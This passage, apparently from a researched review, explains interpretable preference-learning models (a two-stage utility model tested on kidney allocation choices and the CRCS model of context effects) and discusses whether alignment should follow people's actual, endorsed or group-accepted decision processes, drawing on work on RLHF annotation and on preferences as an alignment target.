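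Cousins and colleagues prove that, if the options can be numbered one by one, any choices that satisfy complementarity have the form H(x1, x2) = g(h(x1) − h(x2)). Complementarity alone therefore produces what looks like a two-stage process, in which a person scores each option with h and then uses g to convert the difference between the scores into a choice.

This result explains nothing about how the person decides, because even rock, paper, scissors fits the formula. Give rock a score of 1, paper 2 and scissors 4:

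| Comparison | Difference in scores | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| Rock against paper | −1 | 0 |
| Paper against scissors | −2 | 0 |
| Rock against scissors | −3 | 1 |

Each difference occurs for only one pair, so g can be a list of answers. With more options, the scores 8, 16, 32 and so on keep every difference distinct. The scores identify the options but don't measure how good they are, so a cycle causes no difficulty.

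### From labels to utilities

Weak transitivity and codomain span turn the labels into utilities. The proof in effect measures the distance between two patients in small steps. Codomain span guarantees that for any patient there is another whom the person favours very slightly less, then another very slightly below that one, and so on. Weak transitivity means that the number of steps between two patients fixes the probability of choosing one over the other. The number of steps therefore works as a difference in utility, and the function that converts it into a probability has to be S-shaped:

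H(x1, x2) = σ(h(x1) − h(x2))

The axioms don't determine which S-shaped function to use. Suppose a person chooses P over Q 73 per cent of the time and Q over R 73 per cent of the time. With the logistic function, the person should choose P over R 88 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent with Thurstone's normal curve.

The noninteractive compositionality axiom then splits a patient's utility into separate contributions from each feature. The proof requires the effects of changing two features to add up, but the axiom as worded requires only that their joint effect can be computed from the separate effects. Suppose a patient's utility is log(a + b), where features a and b both start at 1. Raising either one to 3 adds 0.69 to the utility. Raising both adds 1.10, which can be computed from the separate effects but is not their sum, 1.39. This utility satisfies the axiom as worded, but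 it cannot be written as a sum of separate contributions from a and b.

The conditional axiom requires the effects to add up only among patients with the same value on the condition feature. The two formulas at the start of this section follow from these two axioms and the earlier three. If every curve is a straight line and σ is logistic, the result is ordinary logistic regression.

The first of the two kidney studies that Cousins and colleagues used shows how much each step rules out. It described patients by four features with three possible values each, which makes 81 possible patients and 3,240 pairs. If σ is already known, a modeller has to learn this many numbers:

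| Assumptions | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| Complementarity only | 3,240 |
| A utility for each patient | 80 |
| Separate curves, with one condition feature | 20 |
| Separate curves, with no conditions | 8 |
| Straight lines | 4 |

Cousins and colleagues stress that their axioms are weaker than the classical ones, and that weak transitivity alone does not assume a single utility function. But it does imply one when combined with complementarity and codomain span. The model allows features to contribute to utility more flexibly than a weighted sum does, but each patient's utility still does not depend on the patient they are compared with.

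Codomain span also cannot hold for 81 patients, because no patient can be compared with enough others to cover every probability between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore describes an idealised set of options. Its formula may still suit the real set, but the evidence for that has to come from people's choices.

### The tests

Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 15 people from one study of repeated kidney comparisons and 40 from another. They removed the repeated questions, which left about 383 answers per person in the first study and 330 in the second. They also simulated five deciders with known rules and generated 1,000 answers from each. In every case they trained on a random 70 per cent of the answers, tested on the other 30 per cent, and repeated this 20 times.

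The researchers required each curve to only rise or only fall, and fitted the curves in two ways. The cross-entropy version used the same kind of loss as a reward model. The hinge version did not use probabilities and was fitted only to score the chosen patient higher by a clear margin. For the real participants, the software also selected one condition feature for each person.

| Model | 15 people | 40 people | Simulated deciders |
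|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Two-stage, hinge | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Bradley-Terry with a neural network for utility | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Drift-diffusion, with response times | 0.89 | 0.88 | Not tested |
| Generalised additive model | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

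The logistic regression here is the weighted sum from the first section. The generalised additive model also learns a curve for each feature. In the simulations, it came within 0.01 of the two-stage model, which suggests that most of the gain over logistic regression came from allowing curves.

### Recovering rules that are known

The simulated deciders follow rules that people had described in interviews:

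| Decider | Rule |
|---|---|
| DM1 | One point for gaining more years of life than the other patient, one for having any dependents and one for waiting more than six years, plus random noise |
| DM2 | Any dependents before none, then more years of life, then a longer wait |
| DM3 | Points for each dependent, for the rounded logarithm of years of life and for waiting at least five years |
| DM4 | The rounded logarithm of years of life, then more dependents, then a longer wait |
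| DM5 | A tally of the features that favour each patient |

For DM1, the learned curve for dependents jumps between none and one, and the curve for waiting time rises after six years, as DM1's rule requires. A logistic regression has only one slope for each feature, so it could not show either threshold, and the decision tree did not show them clearly. The two-stage model's accuracy for DM1 was 0.76, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression and 0.68 for the tree. Noise in the choices limits how accurate any model can be. Even someone who knew the rule would be right only 84 per cent of the time when one patient led by a single point, and half the time when the patients were level.

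The match to DM1 can't be exact, because one of DM1's points goes to whichever patient would gain more years, but an editing curve gives a patient the same number of points in every comparison.

This problem is worse for DM5, which awards every point that way. Its choices can form a cycle, like the one among patients X, Y and Z in the first section, and no set of curves can reproduce a cycle. The two-stage model predicted better than both logistic regression and a neural network for every simulated decider except DM5. The software learns how a person edits features but always adds up the results, so it cannot detect when someone combines them in another way.

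The simulations show that the method can find thresholds in the choices of a decider who roughly fits its assumptions. The method had 700 training answers per simulated decider, compared with about 270 for a typical participant in the first study. In another test, with only 10 to 100 training answers, the two-stage model reached high accuracy on the simulated deciders with fewer answers than the other models needed, but that test measured the accuracy of the predictions, not of the curves.

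### Why the real choices cannot confirm the rules

The real participants chose between patients without explaining their rules, so there were no known correct curves to compare with the learned ones. Accuracy does not show whether the learned curves are correct either, since the two-stage model and logistic regression were equally accurate in the first study and differed by 0.01 in the second, or about one answer in each person's test set.

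A real threshold could easily leave accuracy unchanged, because few questions test for one directly. In the first study, patients had zero, one or two dependents, and only about 26 of the 115 questions in a typical test set compared a patient with one dependent to a patient with two.

Three values per feature also show little about a curve's shape. The curve for dependents has two steps, from zero to one and from one to two. If the second step is much smaller than the first, the person may have a threshold or may care less about each additional dependent. Distinguishing these two explanations would require patients with three or more dependents.

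Cousins and colleagues illustrate the learned rules with P4, a participant in the first study. According to the fitted model, P4 cared most about dependents and alcohol and mostly ignored past crimes. The first dependent mattered much more than the second. Extra decades of life counted only for patients with no dependents. The model also had approximate thresholds for decades of life and alcohol, but only for some numbers of dependents.

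Logistic regression showed only that dependents and alcohol mattered and that crimes did not. The decision tree showed the effect of dependents on decades of life and the larger step for the first dependent, but not that crimes were unimportant. The two-stage model's accuracy for P4 was 0.78, compared with 0.76 for logistic regression and 0.70 for the tree. The standard deviation of its accuracy across random splits was 0.05, so its 0.02 lead over logistic regression is weak evidence for the extra details.

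The condition is the least certain part of P4's model. The software always picks one feature as the condition, the one that gives the best predictions on a fifth of the training answers. For a typical participant that is about 54 answers, too few to distinguish between features whose accuracy differs by only a few percentage points. A small penalty in the fitting also keeps the conditional curves similar unless the data support a difference.

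Researchers could test P4's rule with two new questions. The first would present two patients who each have one dependent and differ only in decades of life gained. The second would be the same, except that neither patient would have dependents. If the learned rule is right, P4 should be nearly indifferent in the first case and favour the longer gain in the second. A weighted sum predicts the same preference in both cases.

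Cousins and colleagues list the lack of a user study as a limitation. Nobody has yet tested whether people understand the learned curves, trust them or recognise their own reasoning in them. The researchers also say the axioms describe ideal decision-making, the process a person would follow without internal or external constraints. Real people sometimes respond to an option's position or make circular choices, both of which the axioms exclude.

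### Other ways to make the rules readable

Logical rules are an alternative to curves. Zhang, Ren and Li (2026) base *Logic-Logit* on evidence that people often use simple rules to draw up a shortlist and then choose from it. Their method searches for rules that explain the choices, adding useful ones as it goes, because finding the best set directly is computationally very hard. They report better accuracy than rival models on simulated, commercial and healthcare data.

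Both methods need options with listed features. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method that instead finds a small number of preference dimensions in a collection of choice problems and labels each dimension in ordinary language. The labelled dimensions then limit what a model can infer from someone's choices. The researchers report that this improved preference learning in experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films.

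### When the other options change the choice

In the two-stage model, a condition is another feature of the same patient, whereas psychologists use the term "context effect" for a change in preference caused by the other options on offer. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) describes three well-known kinds. In the attraction effect, adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more appealing. In the compromise effect, people favour options in the middle of the range. In the similarity effect, similar options take support from each other, as when two like-minded candidates split the vote.

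*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the attraction effect. Suppose that 70 per cent of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30 per cent a trip to London, both with free coffee. When the same London trip without coffee is added as a third option, the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40 per cent.

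The softmax model cannot produce this result with any fixed utilities, because an added option can only take choices away from the others. Cousins and colleagues' model could not produce it either if it were extended to three options as they propose, using Luce's assumption of fixed odds. They prove that this assumption forces σ to be logistic.

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, argue that context effects can occur when people make the best choice they can with limited information. If people can only estimate utilities roughly, comparing options gives them useful information, so the best choice can depend on what else is available. Some other researchers have taken context effects as evidence that people are irrational or have no stable preferences.

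Suppose someone values hotels by adding cheapness and rating, each measured in standard deviations from the average, but notices only which hotel is ahead on each feature. Hotel A is cheaper and hotel B has the better rating. On average, the higher of two random draws from a normal distribution is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean and the lower is 0.56 below it, so A and B both have an expected utility of 0.

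Now add hotel D, which is dearer than both and has a rating between theirs. The highest of three draws is on average 0.85 above the mean, the middle one is at the mean and the lowest is 0.85 below:

| Hotel | Cheapness | Rating | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | −0.85 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| D | −0.85 | 0 | −0.85 |

B now looks better than A, although neither option has changed and the person's preferences between price and rating are the same. B beats D on both features, which is evidence that B is good, while A beats D on only one.

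If people also have a rough sense of each option's overall value, a large difference in value should outweigh this evidence. Consistent with this, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) found in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* that the attraction effect persisted when a person's choice had consequences but disappeared when the options differed greatly in expected value.

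### A choice model derived from the theory

De Peuter and colleagues turned this theory into a choice model called CRCS, short for Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate. It assumes that a person decides in three steps:

1. The person forms a rough impression of each option's utility, equal to the true utility plus random noise.
2. The person compares every pair of options on each feature and judges one to be higher, lower or about equal. Differences smaller than a set tolerance count as equal, and some judgements are random errors.
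3. The person works out each option's expected utility from the impressions and comparisons together, then chooses the highest.

The tolerance resembles the rule of ignoring small differences from the kidney interviews, which the two-stage model can't represent.

An observer sees only the options and the choice. To calculate the exact probability of a choice, the observer would have to average over every impression and comparison the person might have had, which takes too long. De Peuter and colleagues therefore trained two neural networks on simulated people. One estimates expected utilities from a set of impressions and comparisons. The other predicts choices directly from the options, feature weights, tolerances and noise levels. The researchers then fitted only the weights, tolerances and noise levels to real choices. The networks' assumptions about how people decide therefore come from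 the theory, not from human data.

In a task with three gambles, the first network ranked the options the same way as the slower original calculation in 92 per cent of cases. The second reproduced the original model's range of preference reversals, although it responded less strongly to changes in noise.

### Predicting choices with CRCS

De Peuter and colleagues compared CRCS with the Bradley-Terry model and with Tomlinson and Benson's model (LCL) on four sets of human choices. LCL learns context effects from data without a theory of what causes them. It scores each option by a weighted sum of its features, and shifts the weights according to the average features of the options on offer. For example, the weight on price might grow when all the hotels are expensive. The researchers also built a combined model, LC-CRCS, which adds these shifting weights to CRCS.

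The table shows how much each model reduced the loss on test choices compared with the Bradley-Terry model:

| Choices | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels, described by price and rating | 3.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Two voting districts, judged on compactness | 3.7% | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Six cars, described by 21 features | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Three rental properties, judged on value | 2.9% | 3.1% | 4.4% |

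The hotel and property studies were designed to produce context effects, so their results don't show how much these effects matter in ordinary choices. Even in these studies, the gains were modest. For hotels, CRCS raised the typical probability assigned to a person's choice from 0.39 to 0.41.

LCL beat CRCS on districts and cars, so the cognitive theory does not consistently predict choices better than a model that learns context effects from data. De Peuter and colleagues attribute CRCS's weak result on cars to too few training examples. Some of the cars' features, such as price relative to income, depended on the participant, so the researchers could not generate realistic new sets of cars and had to train the networks on the sets in the human data.

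The theory helped more when the models had few answers to learn from. The researchers used the records of 75 people who had judged rental properties. For each person, each model selected the 25 most informative questions and received the recorded answers one at a time. From the first answer onwards, CRCS and LC-CRCS predicted the person's remaining choices significantly better than the other models. LCL can learn some of the same context effects but needs much more data, whereas CRCS assumes them from the start.

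### Recovering utilities with CRCS

A better account of context should also improve the estimated utilities, which a system would act on. The researchers tested this with the district data, for which other participants had ranked six sets of districts by compactness. They estimated utilities from the pairwise choices and compared the resulting order with these rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones.

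| Model | Kendall's τ | Without constraints on the fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.16 | Not applicable |
| LCL | 0.29 | −0.36 |
| CRCS | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| LC-CRCS | 0.53 | −0.04 |

A τ of 0.62 means that CRCS put about 81 per cent of pairs in the same order as the rankings, compared with 58 per cent for Bradley-Terry. This gain is much larger than the gain in prediction. CRCS also matched the rankings better than LC-CRCS did, although it predicted the choices less well.

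The last column makes the result less convincing. Without constraints, all three context models did worse than the Bradley-Terry model. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that participants had different ideas of compactness, and that the models fitted these differences as context effects. They therefore constrained CRCS to treat feature comparisons as almost free of error and impressions of utility as extremely noisy. They set that noise to about 25, although almost all the simulated people used to train the networks had values below 5. They also tuned the constraints on one of the six rankings they later used for evaluation. The 0.62 depends partly on the researchers' judgement about where the noise came from, and a test on new rankings with the same constraints would be stronger evidence.

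The researchers also simulated designers choosing between car crash structures, drainage networks and ways to synthesise a molecule. In the first two cases, the system made good recommendations after about ten questions. Because the simulated designers chose according to CRCS, these results show that the method can recover preferences when its account of choice is correct. The simulated kidney deciders showed the same for the two-stage model.

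In all the tests on human data, CRCS used a weighted sum for the true utility, so it could account for the influence of other options, but not for a person who counts dependents only as "none" or "any". The general method allows other utility functions, so researchers could add editing curves to CRCS. They would then need choices that distinguish between three explanations for the same answer: a curve in the person's utility, a tolerance for small differences, and an effect of the other options.

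CRCS also works only for sets of a fixed size, so a network trained on choices among three hotels cannot handle four. De Peuter and colleagues think developers could apply it to language-model answers once each answer is described by a list of features. But it would leave out how annotators read and interpret the text. For example, annotators who skip the end of an answer are not comparing all its features.

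## Whether a model should follow the human process

Building people's decision rules into a model takes extra work, and in the kidney studies it raised accuracy over logistic regression by at most one percentage point. Designers who do this need a reason other than better predictions of survey answers.

### Reasons to match the process

A model that shares a person's rule may do better on unfamiliar cases. The weighted sum in the first section predicted all of a person's choices until one patient stood to gain 30 years. A model of the person's actual rule would have predicted that choice too. But people may change their rule for unfamiliar cases, and a model of the old rule would then fail. Cousins and colleagues did not test whether their model predicts choices about new kinds of patient more accurately.

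They also argue that fidelity matters in areas such as healthcare and sentencing, where people need to trust the system. A patient who is refused a kidney can dispute a rule that gives three dependents no more weight than one, but can hardly dispute thousands of network weights. This is mainly an argument for readable models, and a weighted sum is readable even if it describes people's thinking badly. Fidelity has further value when the people inspecting the model are those it is meant to represent, because they can say whether they use a given rule.

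The case for following the human process is stronger where nobody can establish the correct answer. A hospital can check a survival prediction against what happens to the patient, but no later event will show which of two patients should have had the kidney. Cousins and colleagues argue that people then have to evaluate the model's decision process. Two models might favour the same patient in every test question, one because the patient has dependents and the other because the patient is at an age when people tend to have them. Many people would accept one of these rules and reject the other.

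### Expecting a justification

Cousins and colleagues add that people expect an AI system to justify moral decisions in much the same way as a person. They cite *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), which reports two online studies with about 200 US residents each. Participants read that a Florida court had begun to use an AI program in bail decisions. In one study, a judge received advice from either the program or a human and always followed it. In the other, either the program or a human judge made the decision.

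Each participant read eight cases based on real defendants, four involving the program and four involving a human. The cases covered every combination of granting or denying bail and the defendant reoffending or not within two years. After each case, participants rated statements about responsibility from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). One statement was that the program or human should justify the advice or decision.

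This statement received the highest average rating of all, for both the program and humans. Ratings for the program and the human judge differed by only 0.02 points when they made the decision, and human advisers scored 0.17 points higher than the program did as an adviser. Participants expected about as much justification from the program as from the human judge, even though they rated the judge 0.89 points higher on having the authority to act and 0.80 points higher on having the necessary skills.

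The study is stronger evidence that people want decisions justified than that they want programs to reason like humans. Participants never saw a justification, and the statement did not specify what one should contain. A program could cite the law and the defendant's record without following the steps a judge would take, and a judge's written reasons may not describe how the judge reached the decision. Lima and colleagues leave the question of what kinds of explanation people expect to future work. Their participants were also younger, more educated and more liberal than the US population.

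### Reasons to depart from the process

Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough for a recommender system. Someone who is glad to have watched a film has little reason to care how the system chose it. But the system still has to predict what people value, which can differ from what they click on.

A model that faithfully follows the human process also copies its errors. The shoppers who favoured the stockings on the right would presumably not want a shopping assistant that did the same.

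Simple models can make better judgements than the people they imitate. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from 11 personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was more likely to be psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. When he checked the models and the psychologists against the diagnoses, 86 per cent of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg built each model from a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, 79 per cent of the models were still more accurate.

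His explanation is that a bored or tired psychologist will rate the same patient differently on different days, while a formula will not. The model keeps the psychologist's typical weights and drops the fluctuations. It also drops any sound judgement that a weighted sum cannot express, such as noticing that two scores together mean something that neither means alone. Goldberg used an equation that separates these effects:

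model's accuracy = G × E

psychologist's accuracy = G × E × S + skill beyond the weighted sum

E, the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the test scores, averaged 0.46. G, the correlation between that best sum and the psychologist's model, averaged 0.68. S, the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the same model, averaged 0.77. The model's accuracy is therefore G × E = 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Departing from their own weights lowered the psychologists' accuracy by about 0.07, and skill that the weighted sum did not capture raised it by less than 0.05.

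Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also cancels random error. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, and a weighted sum fitted to the average correlated 0.33. Modelling no longer helped once most of the random error was gone, which fits Goldberg's explanation.

Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), asked whether these models succeed because they capture the expert's particular weights. He and Bernard Corrigan had compared them with weighted sums whose weights were random, except that each feature counted in the right direction. The table gives the average correlation with the true outcome:

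| Prediction | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights or better, and equal weights did better still. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding up relevant features consistently. Dawes concluded that people choose relevant features well but combine them poorly. In one study he cites, doctors rated features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then judged overall severity. Their overall judgements did not predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of their feature ratings did.

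Dawes borrows the word "paramorphic" for such models, which reproduce a person's judgements without describing the psychological steps behind them. Their success is a serious objection to the general goal of following the human process, because here the system that followed it less closely made better judgements.

### Why this result needs an outside standard

When a psychologist and a model disagreed, the patient's diagnosis showed which was right, but kidney allocation has no such standard. If someone's choice doesn't match the weights fitted to their choices, they may have made a mistake, or they may have considered something the model leaves out. Repeating the question can reveal a mistake, but a person can also consistently give an answer they would regret.

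Random weights would also be much less acceptable in allocation. Two weighted sums can be closely correlated even when they emphasise different features. If features X and Y are unrelated and vary equally, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. Someone predicting grades can use either sum if both track the outcome. In allocation, the weights represent what people care about, and people would argue over the patients whom the two sums rank differently.

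Part of Goldberg's argument does carry over, because a person may prefer a model's consistent use of their weights to the answers they give on a bad day. One participant in the food project did so because he distrusted his case-by-case decisions. But that preference doesn't show that the model is more accurate. Consistency also doesn't protect against shared misconceptions, because a model fitted to people who all overrate the same feature will overrate it too.

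### Ends from people and means from an algorithm

Zilberstein and colleagues asked people about outcomes and left the policy to an algorithm, so how people choose between patients is largely irrelevant to their approach. Their heart policy did not need to rank patients as any participant would. Because participants judged imaginary combinations of outcomes, the same weights could guide a new policy if the supply of donors or clinical practice changed.

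Dawes describes an earlier dispute that ended in a similar way. In 1974, Denver's police wanted a hollow-point bullet that would be more likely to stop someone from firing back. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said it would cause far worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets, which mixed a question of policy with one of ballistics. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then asked ballistics experts to rate bullets for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three ratings equally. They found a bullet better than the existing one on all three, and the city adopted it.

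The separation is harder when people care about the means themselves. Some participants in the kidney interviews thought it fair to serve patients in order. They might object to a policy that ignored the queue, even if it saved more years of life, and none of the six outcomes in the heart survey would have captured that objection. Designers could add a rule about the queue, but only if they had asked people about more than outcomes. People can also use heuristics when they answer questions about outcomes, so if a participant looks only at survival, designers would still have to find out whether that person considers the other outcomes unimportant.

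### What annotators are there to do

For language models, the value of following annotators' decision process depends on why developers consult the annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may act as an extension of the designers, making the judgements the designers would make if they had time. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority because of whom they represent, so that their decision gives designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree with it.

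| Role | Coyne's example | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Whether a model's tone should be excited or neutral | Agreement with the designers' own answers, or among annotators |
| Evidence about facts | Whether advice on a medicine's dose is correct | Annotators' expertise, and agreement among them |
| Evidence about a community's views | Whether quoting offensive song lyrics is offensive | Whether the annotators reflect the community |
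| Authority | Whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election | Whether the annotators are a fair, representative sample |

Agreement among annotators is a poor test when they are meant to represent a divided public, because the designers also need to know about the disagreement. Agreement can also mislead when annotators supply evidence about facts, if they have all missed the same mistake.

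Developers have used annotators in different roles. OpenAI said it was aligning InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, to its researchers' preferences, and it tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne warns against mixing incompatible roles. If developers ask annotators to represent the public and then remove those who disagree with the company, the remaining annotators no longer represent the public. The company could still cite their judgements to shift responsibility for decisions it had in effect made itself.

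Coyne's distinction also helps settle when a reward model should correct people's choices. The developers of the Skywork reward models swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs and improved benchmark accuracy. If annotators are supplying evidence about facts, the swaps are a sensible way to remove errors, much like Goldberg's models, but if annotators hold authority, the swaps overrule them. If annotators stand in for the designers, the model should match the designers' way of judging, and an annotator's personal heuristics matter only as a source of error.

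### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute that an aligned system should satisfy people's preferences, which many supporters and opponents of process fidelity assume. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a utility function fitted to choices loses much of what matters.

A single utility also assumes that people can always compare the values involved. Suppose someone cannot decide between a patient who would gain more years and one who has dependents. If they were indifferent, one extra month of life for the first patient should lead them to choose that patient. If they were torn between the two considerations, they might still be unable to decide. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent the difference between being indifferent and being torn.

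Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a theory of how to satisfy preferences cannot be used to determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose aligning each system with standards for its social role, which the people concerned would negotiate and agree on. A kidney allocation system would then have to meet the standards of a fair allocator, and these might rule out counting a patient's dependents, even if most people count them when they choose. The researchers still see a place for learning rewards from people in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

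They present their paper as a critical review and research agenda rather than a decisive argument. Under their proposal, designers would still have to ask people which standards they accept, and the answers could depend on how the designers word the questions and whom they invite. The decision process would matter because people's reasons are evidence about which standards they could agree on. The system would no longer have to copy how any one person applies those reasons.

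### When the system changes the person

Another difficulty is that people may decide differently once they start using the system. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that preferences have several layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to lasting values, and that interaction with technology can change them. Asking about a preference is part of that interaction. They cite research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

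If they are right, a good match between a model and its users can be misleading outside recommender systems too. Suppose a hospital committee spends a year using a program that always lists years of life gained first. Its members might come to give those years more weight, and the program's model would then describe them better even though no one had improved it. Researchers could check for this by recording the members' choices before they use the program, then comparing later changes with those of a committee that never used it.

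Kanwal and Tran want alignment to cover the influence AI systems have on people's preferences. Designers would regulate this influence so that changes in preferences remain coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. Their paper offers a theoretical framework and does not test a system built this way. Acceptance on reflection may be the hardest requirement to meet, because someone who has used a persuasive system for a year may judge whether it changed them for the better using what they learned from it.

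### Actual, endorsed and acceptable processes

Some of the dispute comes from using "the human process" for three different things. One is the process a person actually uses. Another is the process they would endorse on reflection, and a third is a process that a group could accept. For a member of the hospital committee, these might differ as follows:

| Process | Position on the screen | Dependents | How to check a model of it |
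|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Slightly favours the patient on the left | Counts only "none" or "any" | New choices, repeated questions and records of reading |
| Endorsed on reflection | Ignores it | Counts each one, but each adds less than the last | The member's considered verdict on the rule and its consequences |
| Acceptable to the group | Ignores it | Does not count them | Discussion among the people the rule would affect |

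The axioms of Cousins and colleagues describe an idealised decision process. The researchers ask whether their approach aligns a system with the way people decide or with an improved version of it, and they see merit in both aims.

The two aims require different evidence. A model of the endorsed process should predict the member's ordinary choices less well than a model that includes the preference for the left side of the screen, so a small loss of accuracy does not count against it. But designers could then dismiss any failed prediction as a mistake the person would disown. To guard against this, they could ask people which influences they reject before showing them which patients would gain or lose. Almost everyone would reject screen position, but people are likely to disagree about whether a second dependent should count, and some may change their minds when they see the results.

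Knowing which rule each member endorses does not settle which rule the group should follow either. If half the committee endorses counting dependents and the other half thinks it unfair to childless patients, averaging their views would give dependents half the weight, which nobody endorsed. The members might instead agree on a procedure that none of them would use alone, such as drawing lots between patients with equally strong medical claims.
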